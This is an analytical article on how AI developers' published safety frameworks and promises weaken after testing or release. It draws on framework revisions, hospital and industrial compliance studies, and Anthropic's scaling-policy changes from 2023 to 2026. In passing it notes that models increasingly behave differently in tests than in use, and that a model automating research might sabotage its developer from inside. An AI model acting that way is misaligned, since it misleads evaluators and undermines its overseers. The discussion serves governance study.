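# Erosion of AI safety commitments after approval or release

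## What was promised, and which milestones matter

AI developers have made promises about how they will test, restrict and guard their most capable models. A safety commitment is any public promise by a developer to do something, or refrain from something, for the sake of safety, whether or not a law backs it. A commitment erodes when the promise, or the practice behind it, weakens without an equally strong replacement or a fall in risk that justifies the change. The definition includes these conditions because developers also revise promises for good reasons, such as finding that a test measures the wrong thing or that a filter blocks only legitimate users, such as chemistry students.

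Many of the promises concern a particular event, such as a test or a launch, and it is unclear how binding they remain afterward.

Most of the promises date from four rounds. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments, including internal and external security testing before release. AGORA, a database of AI policy texts, has the wording under *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On September 19, 2023, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which it expected to "evolve over time". It has since revised the policy many times and, in doing so, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop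 or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the AI evaluation non-profit METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. It usually includes a capability threshold, an evaluation, a set of safeguards and a decision.

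The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger measures, such as the ability to walk a beginner through making a biological weapon. The evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. Some prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, and others limit what users can get out of the model, for example by filtering requests. The decision covers who can approve going ahead and what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

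All twelve AI safety frameworks that METR compared describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

A threshold and a safeguard together make an if-then commitment. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), this means that if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. OpenAI's framework is a fairly complete example. The description below covers the version in force in December 2025 and draws on METR's excerpts and on the reading by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

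1. OpenAI sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. Evaluators try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They use the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a model that refuses can look ignorant when it is only polite.
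3. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel.
4. If the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, which have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment.
5. The panel makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and may accept the remaining risk or act without the panel. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.
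6. OpenAI releases the model and publishes the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons. Developers generally do this in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards.

Two of these steps depend on judging whether the help was "meaningful" and whether the safeguards were "sufficient", and no score can settle either question. A company could become more lenient on both without changing the wording of its framework.

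Commitments of this kind have changed what companies do. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

### The milestones

A milestone is a point at which a developer gets clearance to go on. Four of them come up again and again.

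Passing an evaluation means the model tested below the threshold, so the stronger measures do not apply. The pass can also cover later models. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one needed no further testing. Anthropic defined that phrase as a fourfold increase in effective computing power on risk-relevant tests, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques.

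Internal review comes next, and who conducts it varies by company. Microsoft leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, Meta to "a leadership team", and Cohere to its chief scientist.

Outside approval from a regulator or government tester has been the rarest of the four. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the following edition of their report, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Giving testers access is a weaker check, and an early attempt at it went badly. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before deployment, but by late April 2024 three had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit*.

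Release is when users get access to the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still add a filter or withdraw the model later, but one that publishes the weights for download cannot take them back.

### Four things that often get run together

When critics accuse a company of going back on its safety promises, they may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

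*The developer weakens the written promise.* Anyone can show this by comparing the two versions of the document. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and later as acceleration "from historical rates". Without the number, two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

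*The promise stands but practice falls short.* Detecting this requires finding out what the company did, because the text of the promise alone doesn't show it. This is sometimes easy, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (another name for a system card) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. It is usually hard, because the conduct happens inside the company.

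*The developer loosens a released model's safeguards.* It might relax a filter, open the model to more users or let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). It can do this without updating its framework or the system card, which then describes an earlier version of the product. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its framework, where it treats enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features as possible grounds for a new review.

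The evidence behind a clearance can go out of date even when nobody changes anything. Outsiders find new ways around the filters or build better software around the model, which can then do things it could not do in the test. OpenAI regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Some of the evidence may also have been weaker than it looked from the start, since models increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use (Bengio et al., 2026). Outdated evidence does not itself break a commitment, but it becomes erosion when the developer keeps relying on the old result, so several frameworks schedule reassessments. Microsoft, for example, promises an initial reassessment of the models its framework covers at least every six months.

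### Telling erosion from learning

A weaker rule may be a better rule. Five questions help to separate a developer that has learned something from one that has let a promise slip:

1. Did the developer give notice of the change?
2. Did it give a reason?
3. Did an equal measure replace the old one?
4. Did the change come just before the old rule would have applied?
5. Can an outsider check?

The Seoul signatories have already accepted the duties behind questions 1 and 2. They wrote that their approaches might evolve and that they would disclose any changes, with reasons, in public updates. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how well developers do this. It collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For eight of those pairs, the developer had published some account of the revision. Someone reading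 only those accounts could not properly identify 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64%. If an account only has to indicate the general type of commitment, the share falls to 30%. So a company can announce that its framework has changed, and explain why at length, without telling readers which commitments changed.

The 64% figure is uncertain because Zhu used language models for the first round of coding and for all the reliability checks, and no other human coded the changes independently. The coders also agreed less about whether a change had been properly announced than about whether it weakened a commitment.

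The figure on replacement most likely to be quoted is that 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If those are counted as changes too, the 230 make up just under half of the total. Judging whether the new commitments compensate for the old ones requires reading them side by side, not just counting them.

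A revision shortly before a launch is at best weak evidence that a company loosened a rule to let the launch go ahead, because companies often discover that a rule is badly written when they first have to apply it. The stated reason for the revision is more credible if it would have been just as good had the model tested well below the threshold.

Outside checks require at least the old text, which may not be available. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a changed version at the same web address or under the same version label. Two contained material changes.

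An invented case shows how the questions work together. A company named Larkspur promises not to release any model that scores above 60 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until an outside team has spent four weeks attacking the model's biology filter. In March a new model scores 71. In April Larkspur publishes a "streamlined" framework that calls for outside testing "where appropriate", and announces that it has added a second automated filter. In May it releases the model.

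Larkspur gave notice of a new framework, but not of the one change that mattered. The word "streamlined" describes the editing but doesn't explain why the rule changed. The second filter is a real safeguard, but hardly equal to testing by the outside team, which was there to find out whether the filtering works. Adding another untested filter doesn't help anyone find that out. The old rule would have applied within weeks. An outsider who saved the earlier version can confirm that the wording changed, but can learn of the figure of 71 only if Larkspur publishes it. Erosion is a much better interpretation of these facts.

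Now suppose that Larkspur had also published a trial in April in which novices using the model did no better at laboratory work than novices using a search engine. The timing would be just as awkward, but outsiders could examine the reason for the change, and there would be some evidence that the risk is lower than the test score implied. The change would then start to look like learning. The answers differ in weight. A good reason with checkable evidence can outweigh bad timing, but notice without a reason counts for very little.

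Even the harsher verdict would apply only to Larkspur's text. The company might still hire the outside team in May, because "where appropriate" allows it to. Stelling and colleagues make this point about real revisions: a developer may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the reverse. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks were still limited in early 2026, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. Comparisons of versions, including Zhu's, therefore show what developers promised but give only indirect evidence of what they did.

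The wording still matters because it determines what anyone can hold the company to. If Larkspur skips the outside test in May, it has broken no promise. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text ends up treating every unannounced change as part of the baseline. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and it would presumably judge Larkspur by the April version.

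## Why compliance can fall after a check has been passed

A company can make a safety promise in good faith and have much less reason to keep it a year later. In the 1970s, economists studying governments explained how this can happen without dishonesty or short-sightedness. Researchers who study accidents have a different explanation, that standards slip without anyone deciding to lower them. Both explanations give reason to expect weaker compliance after a check is over. The best measurements come from hospitals, factories and chemical plants, not AI companies, and they only partly support that expectation.

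### Promises that are best to make and costly to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds there. A government could achieve this by refusing to build dams and levees, as long as people believed the refusal. But once houses are standing, it is best to protect them, even for a government that meant what it said. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army engineers build the levees afterwards.

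Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because the policy that was best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Patents are another example. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics lists the 1977 article as one of the two behind the award.

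The mathematics is short. Take two periods, and let W be social welfare, π₂ the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods. A government that can fix π₂ in advance chooses the value at which

∂W/∂π₂ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂W/∂x₁ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term, which begins with ∂x₁/∂π₂, is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. A government that waits until the second period to choose leaves this term out, because x₁ has already happened and the choice can no longer affect it. Its choice matches the one it would have made in advance only if the term is zero. Kydland and Prescott stress that officials who leave the term out are neither stupid nor evil, and that they take full account of the future.

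Applied to AI developers, the analogy puts the company in the government's place. The people who act early because of its promise are legislators who hold off on a law, testers who clear a model, customers who sign contracts and researchers who take jobs there. Once they have acted, the company has received most of the benefit it will get from the promise, but much of the burden of keeping it is still to come.

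The flood-plain analogy is inexact in one respect. People there expect the government to build levees, so its promise not to build them fools nobody. If legislators and customers are equally far-sighted, a company gains very little from an unenforceable safety promise, and one that intends to keep its promise should want to make it enforceable. If they are less far-sighted, the company benefits from the promise while they bear the risk that it will be broken.

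Kydland and Prescott propose replacing discretion with rules that are simple, so that everyone notices a deviation, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that new fiscal and monetary rules take effect only after a two-year delay. This approach fits AI awkwardly, because two years covers several generations of models, and a safety rule that turns out to test the wrong thing would stay in force throughout. The emergency exception would also be broad, because a company can easily see a rival's launch as an emergency.

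### An illustration with numbers

A toy model shows what changes at the check. All its numbers are invented. A developer has promised a safeguard that will delay its product, and is deciding whether to skip it. The decision depends on:

- D, the cost of the delay: 100
- p, the chance that someone discovers a breach: 0.5
- S, the sanction for a discovered breach, and R, the loss of reputation: 80 together (say 50 and 30)
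- A, the value of the approval the developer is seeking: 400
- q, the chance that a breach costs it that approval: 0.3

Before the check, the developer complies if p(S + R) + qA is greater than D. The left side is 40 + 120 = 160, which is greater than D, so it complies. Once the developer has the approval, qA drops out. The remaining 40 is less than D, so the developer gains by skipping the safeguard. Its behavior changes because the approval provided three quarters of its incentive to comply, not because it has become less honest.

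Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Situation | Expected cost of a breach | Cost of complying | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 160 | 100 | Yes |
| After the check | 40 | 100 | No |
| Before the check, close rival | 160 | 170 | No |
| After the check, rule rewritten first | 15 | 100 | No |
| After the check, approval revocable | 160 | 100 | Yes |
| Approval revocable, but worth only 100 by now | 70 | 100 | No |
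| After the check, safeguard already built | 40 | 30 | Yes |

A close rival raises D, because customers who leave during a delay may not come back. If D rises far enough, the developer breaks its promise even before the check. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI against criteria from political theory. Voluntary commitments by the leading labs rate worst, failing four of the six criteria. Rost acknowledges that these are one person's ratings, and they don't measure how much rivalry has changed any company's behaviour.

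A company that rewrites a safety commitment avoids the penalty for breaching it, since it can't breach a promise it has withdrawn. The company then risks only damage to its reputation, which depends on somebody noticing the change. Zhu's study of framework revisions suggests that people often won't notice such changes.

A power to revoke the approval restores the qA term, which is part of the reason for conditional drug approvals. With these numbers, the developer complies if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 15%, because 0.15 × 400 is 60, the gap between 40 and 100. Even a 15% chance is hard to make believable, because developers know that regulators may hesitate to withdraw a product many people rely on. An approval also loses value as the product ages. When a successor is a few months away and the old model's approval is worth only 100, even a 30% chance of losing it is not enough.

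The last row is the main reason not to expect erosion everywhere. The original cost of 100 covered building the safeguard and waiting for it. If running it afterwards costs only 30, a weak incentive is enough to keep it running. So the model predicts erosion mostly where keeping a promise means losing money or customers month after month, as with human review of flagged conversations or a filter that annoys paying chemists. Promises should hold up better where most of the cost came up front, and also where managers care about the risk itself, which the model leaves out.

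### Drift without a decision

A safety standard can also give way without anybody weighing up a breach, which the model does not cover. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the best-known account of such a case, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage them, but on an early flight it did. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a comfortable margin, and accepted it. Later flights returned with more damage but no disaster, and after each one the engineers accepted a wider range of damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's procedures.

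The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described pressures that can erode safety in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as a space with three boundaries, which are economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe performance. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. Both pressures move the work toward the third boundary, and nobody can see exactly where it is. Having several layers of protection can make this worse, because when one layer weakens, the others still catch the errors and nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk.

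Larkspur, the invented company with the biology filter, could drift in this way after release. At first, two analysts read every flagged conversation within a day. Then usage triples, so they read only a sample. Customers complain about false alarms, so an engineer raises the filter's threshold for flagging. A second filter catches most of what the first one misses, and no incident follows. There is a good reason for each change, but the system card still describes the original arrangement.

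Gradual drift from a standard needs a different remedy from a calculated breach. A bigger fine can deter a company that is considering a breach, but it does little for people who think they are complying. They need someone to compare current practice with the original standard. Data should also help distinguish the two causes, because compliance should drop suddenly if the end of the check removes an incentive and decline slowly if standards drift.

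Vaughan and Rasmussen do not establish how common drift is. Vaughan worked backwards from a disaster, and many other organisations must have accepted an anomaly after careful analysis and been right. Drift and learning can feel the same to the people involved.

### Hospitals after the inspectors leave

Hospitals provide the closest test, because accreditors inspect them on known dates and patient records cover the months before and after. *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2014) followed a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi for 48 months, from one year before an accreditation survey in December 2009 to three years after it. Each month, physicians who did not know the study's aims audited a random 24% of patient records, about 12,000 over the whole study. The hospital's score was the average of 23 measures, such as whether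 staff had completed consent forms and assessed each patient's risk of falling. The accreditor did no monitoring in the three years after its visit.

In the months before the survey, the score rose by 2.19 percentage points a month. Immediately afterwards it fell by a modest 3.95 points (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 6.39).

Devkaran and O'Farrell also describe a slow decline of 2.16 points a month after the survey, but in their equation the coefficient of −2.16 is the change in slope. The score had been rising by 2.19 points a month, so its slope after the survey was about +0.03, which is nearly flat. A fall of 2.16 points a month would have taken almost 78 points off the score in three years. *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability* (2019), a follow-up study by Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues, reports that the hospital averaged 79.5% before the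 survey and 93% after it. The flattening is weak evidence of slackening, since a score in the nineties has little room left to rise.

The individual measures are more informative than the average. Completion of consent forms for anaesthesia and sedation fell by about 15 points, as did compliance with the "time-out", a safety check around surgery. Both take effort with every patient. Mortality and surgical infection rates showed no significant change. This pattern fits the idea that tasks requiring repeated effort are the first to be neglected, although compliance with other per-patient tasks, such as assessing the risk of falls, held steady.

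The study covers one hospital, has no comparison hospital, and relies on what staff recorded. Devkaran also worked in quality and patient safety for Al Noor, a group with the same name as the hospital.

The follow-up study tracked 27 measures over 96 months and three accreditations at a 650-bed public hospital in the same city. Devkaran and colleagues found no significant drop in the overall score after any of the three surveys. Average compliance was 89.2% before the first survey and 95.2%, 96.3% and 97.4% after the first, second and third. If staff had become less careful between surveys, the score should have risen before the second and third and fallen again afterwards, but it did neither. Month-to-month variation also shrank. This is fairly strong evidence against a general rule that compliance falls after a check, but it comes from the same small group of researchers. *Impact of joint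 commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a review of the field, reports only four studies using this kind of time series, three of them by that group.

Studies of patients' health test more broadly whether accreditation has a lasting benefit. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes and classed 15 as showing a positive effect and five as showing none, with no study negative overall. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found fewer deaths from heart attack and stroke after accreditation than before. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, however, found no clear gains and a rise in hospital deaths that the researchers could not explain. These mixed results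 suggest that the effect depends a good deal on what the accreditor requires and on whether the hospital really changes how it works.

Researchers can use unannounced inspections to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of preparing. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 others. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower during inspections (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), which would amount to roughly 290 fewer deaths. At major teaching hospitals the difference was 0.38 points.

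The interval nearly reaches zero, but the researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. Infection rates, which inspectors look at closely, did not change. The researchers suspect that doctors were more attentive, but they couldn't confirm it.

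This result is only partly suitable as evidence of erosion. The comparison weeks include the weeks before the inspection, so the study shows that the hospitals briefly improved on their ordinary standard, not that they fell below it. A check can therefore record better behaviour than the organisation shows in a normal week. A regulator that uses the inspection week as its baseline will then mistake a return to normal for erosion.

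### Promises without sanctions, and inspections with them

The chemical industry's American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, when public trust in the industry was low after the Bhopal disaster, a leak in India that killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt codes covering more than 100 management practices, but there was almost no enforcement. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

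King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers. In the simpler of two statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. In the stricter model, which controls for lasting differences between firms, the programme had no significant effect. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that it did harm, and the safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

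Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, considered that evidence unreliable. Companies choose whether to join, which could bias the comparison in either direction, and few changed status during the period, so the stricter model relied on few cases. They therefore used facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join, reasoning that pressure on a plant in New Jersey might push the company into the programme without directly changing emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they too found no reduction in pollution relative to non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, rose by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly one year's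 reduction.

Responsible Care had no test to pass, so neither study shows a company relaxing after passing one. The programme is closer to the toy model with S near zero and companies receiving the reputational benefit on joining. The industry as a whole did not get worse, and King and Lenox report that its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years they studied, though the programme doesn't seem to have been the reason. Both studies mostly describe the programme before it introduced outside certification in 2002.

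Safety can also improve after a check, as it did after random workplace inspections in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. Employers' own injury logs would have been misleading, because inspectors often make firms record injuries more thoroughly, which can look like a rise in injuries. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

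Levine called this study a randomized trial, the gold standard, but a US Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as moderate. The state picked firms for inspection at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they built a comparison group by matching. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result fairly credible. The sample contains only single-site firms with at least ten employees in hazardous industries.

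The toy model would predict that the effect of one visit could last five years only if complying had become less burdensome, which may have happened. Levine suggests that firms fixed a problem, learned something from the inspector, or became more aware of hazards. A guard on a machine stays in place after the inspector leaves, whereas staff have to fill in a new consent form for each patient. This difference could explain why injuries stayed down in California while compliance with some paperwork requirements fell in Abu Dhabi, but nobody has tested it directly across the two settings.

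### What carries over to AI developers

The same pattern may hold for AI companies. Effort rises around a check, and routines that take work or money every time are the most likely to slip. Permanent changes can last for years, and a promise with no outside verification or penalty may change nothing. The sizes of these effects can't be applied to AI companies, however. For example, a four-point drop in hospital record-keeping gives no basis for predicting how far an AI company will relax its misuse monitoring.

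The small number of AI developers can both help and hinder compliance. King and Lenox draw on Mancur Olson's theory that small groups find it easier to provide a shared benefit, because one or two members may gain enough from it to provide most of it themselves. A leading AI lab would suffer badly from a scandal that discredited the whole industry, so it has some reason to maintain standards even if others don't. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation body also had few members, and research cited by King and Lenox found that it worked well. But regulation had reduced competition between the power companies, and a federal regulator stood behind the industry body. The body twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers, by contrast, compete hard, and the legal powers over them are new and patchy.

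Frequent releases also affect compliance. The Abu Dhabi hospitals went three years between surveys, whereas a developer that releases an AI model every few months is never far from its next check. In the model, this restores qA, provided that whoever clears the next release looks at how the developer treated the last one, including whether the promised monitoring is still running and whether the filter is as strict as it was at launch. Testing the new AI model's abilities doesn't show this. Short cycles also raise D, since a month's delay uses up a large share of an AI model's commercial life, and they give staff many more occasions to make small exceptions.

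Measurement is the hardest part to transfer to AI. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry because American law makes plants report their toxic emissions, and they warn that in many industries a similar study "would be almost impossible". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, as Rost notes, but an evaluation of an AI model can't prove that a dangerous capability is absent. Some safeguards would be easier to track than capabilities. For example, a developer could report each month what share of flagged conversations its staff reviewed and how long they took to fix reported ways around the filter. Reporting would have to start well before a release, because Devkaran and O'Farrell could identify the drop in compliance after the survey only by comparing the results with those from the year before.

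## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. It has since revised the policy eight times, and it dropped the promise in the fourth revision, in February 2026. Nine months later the company delayed training its next model, although no rule required it to. Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online and logs the changes, so outsiders can trace this promise more easily than most.

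### The promise in its first form

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level had its own rules for securing the weights and releasing the model.

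If a model reached ASL-3 before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause scaling or hold the model back until they were. The company also promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Without that promise, the duty to pause would have been easy to escape, because Anthropic could have waited to define a danger level until it reached it, when it would most want its model to pass.

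The pause commitment was always conditional. The 2023 text had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, and the board could amend the policy. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In a post on the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected from the start that the safeguards for the highest levels would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models reached those levels. The company could still keep its promise without those safeguards by pausing, which was the stated consequence of failing to build them.

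### The 2024 rewrite

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic kept its central promise but loosened many of the requirements around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. Instead of running tests specified in advance, staff had to make a case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. The maximum gap between full assessments rose from three months to six. Anthropic replaced a fixed sixfold buffer in effective computing power, meant to stop a model from crossing a threshold unnoticed between tests, with a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect the results. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggered stricter safeguards and became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research,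 which became important two years later.

At the same time, Anthropic reported that it had broken its own rules in their first year. Its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists a round of evaluations that finished three days late, tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

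Anthropic admitted to breaches that no outsider could have found, which is good evidence of honesty, but it responded to two of them by relaxing the rule. A three-day overrun hardly justifies doubling the interval between assessments. Anthropic's better argument is that quarterly deadlines pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. It also argued that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set a buffer. That is probably true, and dropping a number that nobody can measure looks like learning from experience. But the buffer was there to allow for error, and after October 2024 Anthropic could go twice as long between assessments with no fixed margin.

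### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. As a precaution, it put the model under ASL-3 protections, which it had not done with any earlier model. Anthropic had changed the policy twice in the eight weeks before the release.

On March 31 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. It wrote in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Around the time of the model's launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic was releasing an ASL-3 model without having defined ASL-4, which it had once promised to do first, and called this quiet backpedalling.

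Calling the decision "quiet" is about half right. The policy's changelog records it plainly, but the entry for the same date in Anthropic's update log mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds and leaves out the one it replaced. Someone who read only the update log would have thought that Anthropic had added a promise. Zhu found this kind of gap when comparing developers' accounts of their revisions with the texts.

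The other change came on May 14, eight days before the launch. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had excluded from this requirement were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out that, in practice, the company no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. Greenblatt doubted that, since outsiders did not know how many employees had such access. He also objected to a company weakening a requirement just before having to meet it.

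Anthropic says in the changelog that ASL-3 did not require protection against employees who could steal the model's weights. It argues that the biological danger at that level comes from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters on nearly any request) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view they barely affect the risk. It also argues that a model that automates research is dangerous mostly because it might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

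This reason passes one of the tests for distinguishing learning from erosion, because it would have been just as good if Opus 4 had scored far below the threshold. But a single insider who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not recall the weights the way it could patch a jailbreak. The argument therefore depends on how unlikely such a theft is, which in turn depends on the number of employees Greenblatt asked about.

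### Version 3.0 drops the unilateral pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold, those the company plans to take whatever its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For a model that could automate AI research, the industry measures call for a strong argument that not even teams backed by leading states could steal the weights and cause a catastrophe with them. The company's own measures include research projects on security, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments and published reports. The policy still requires Anthropic to delay, but only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

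Anthropic gave three reasons, which it said added up to a structural problem:

- The thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
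- Washington had moved toward competitiveness and growth, and federal safety rules had made little headway.
- The highest safeguards might be out of reach for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its top security standard, against the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

The underlying argument is that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting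 the company's safety work.

The argument about competition is a serious one, because a pause by one company alone could well leave the world no safer. Anthropic says it also considered and rejected a more convenient option, which was to define ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have kept the promise on paper but made its erosion much harder to see.

Competition was already a known problem before 2026. A promise to pause only matters when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the main reason has always been that competitors would continue. A company that will stop only if the others stop has promised very little about its own conduct. Anthropic gave up the duty in anticipation of a scenario in which one developer paused and the rest raced on, which it conceded in version 3.0 "has not yet arisen". It could have weakened the duty without dropping it, by committing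 to a pause of fixed length or by keeping the duty until a named competitor had crossed the threshold without safeguards. The footnote of October 2024 already allowed for something like the second option.

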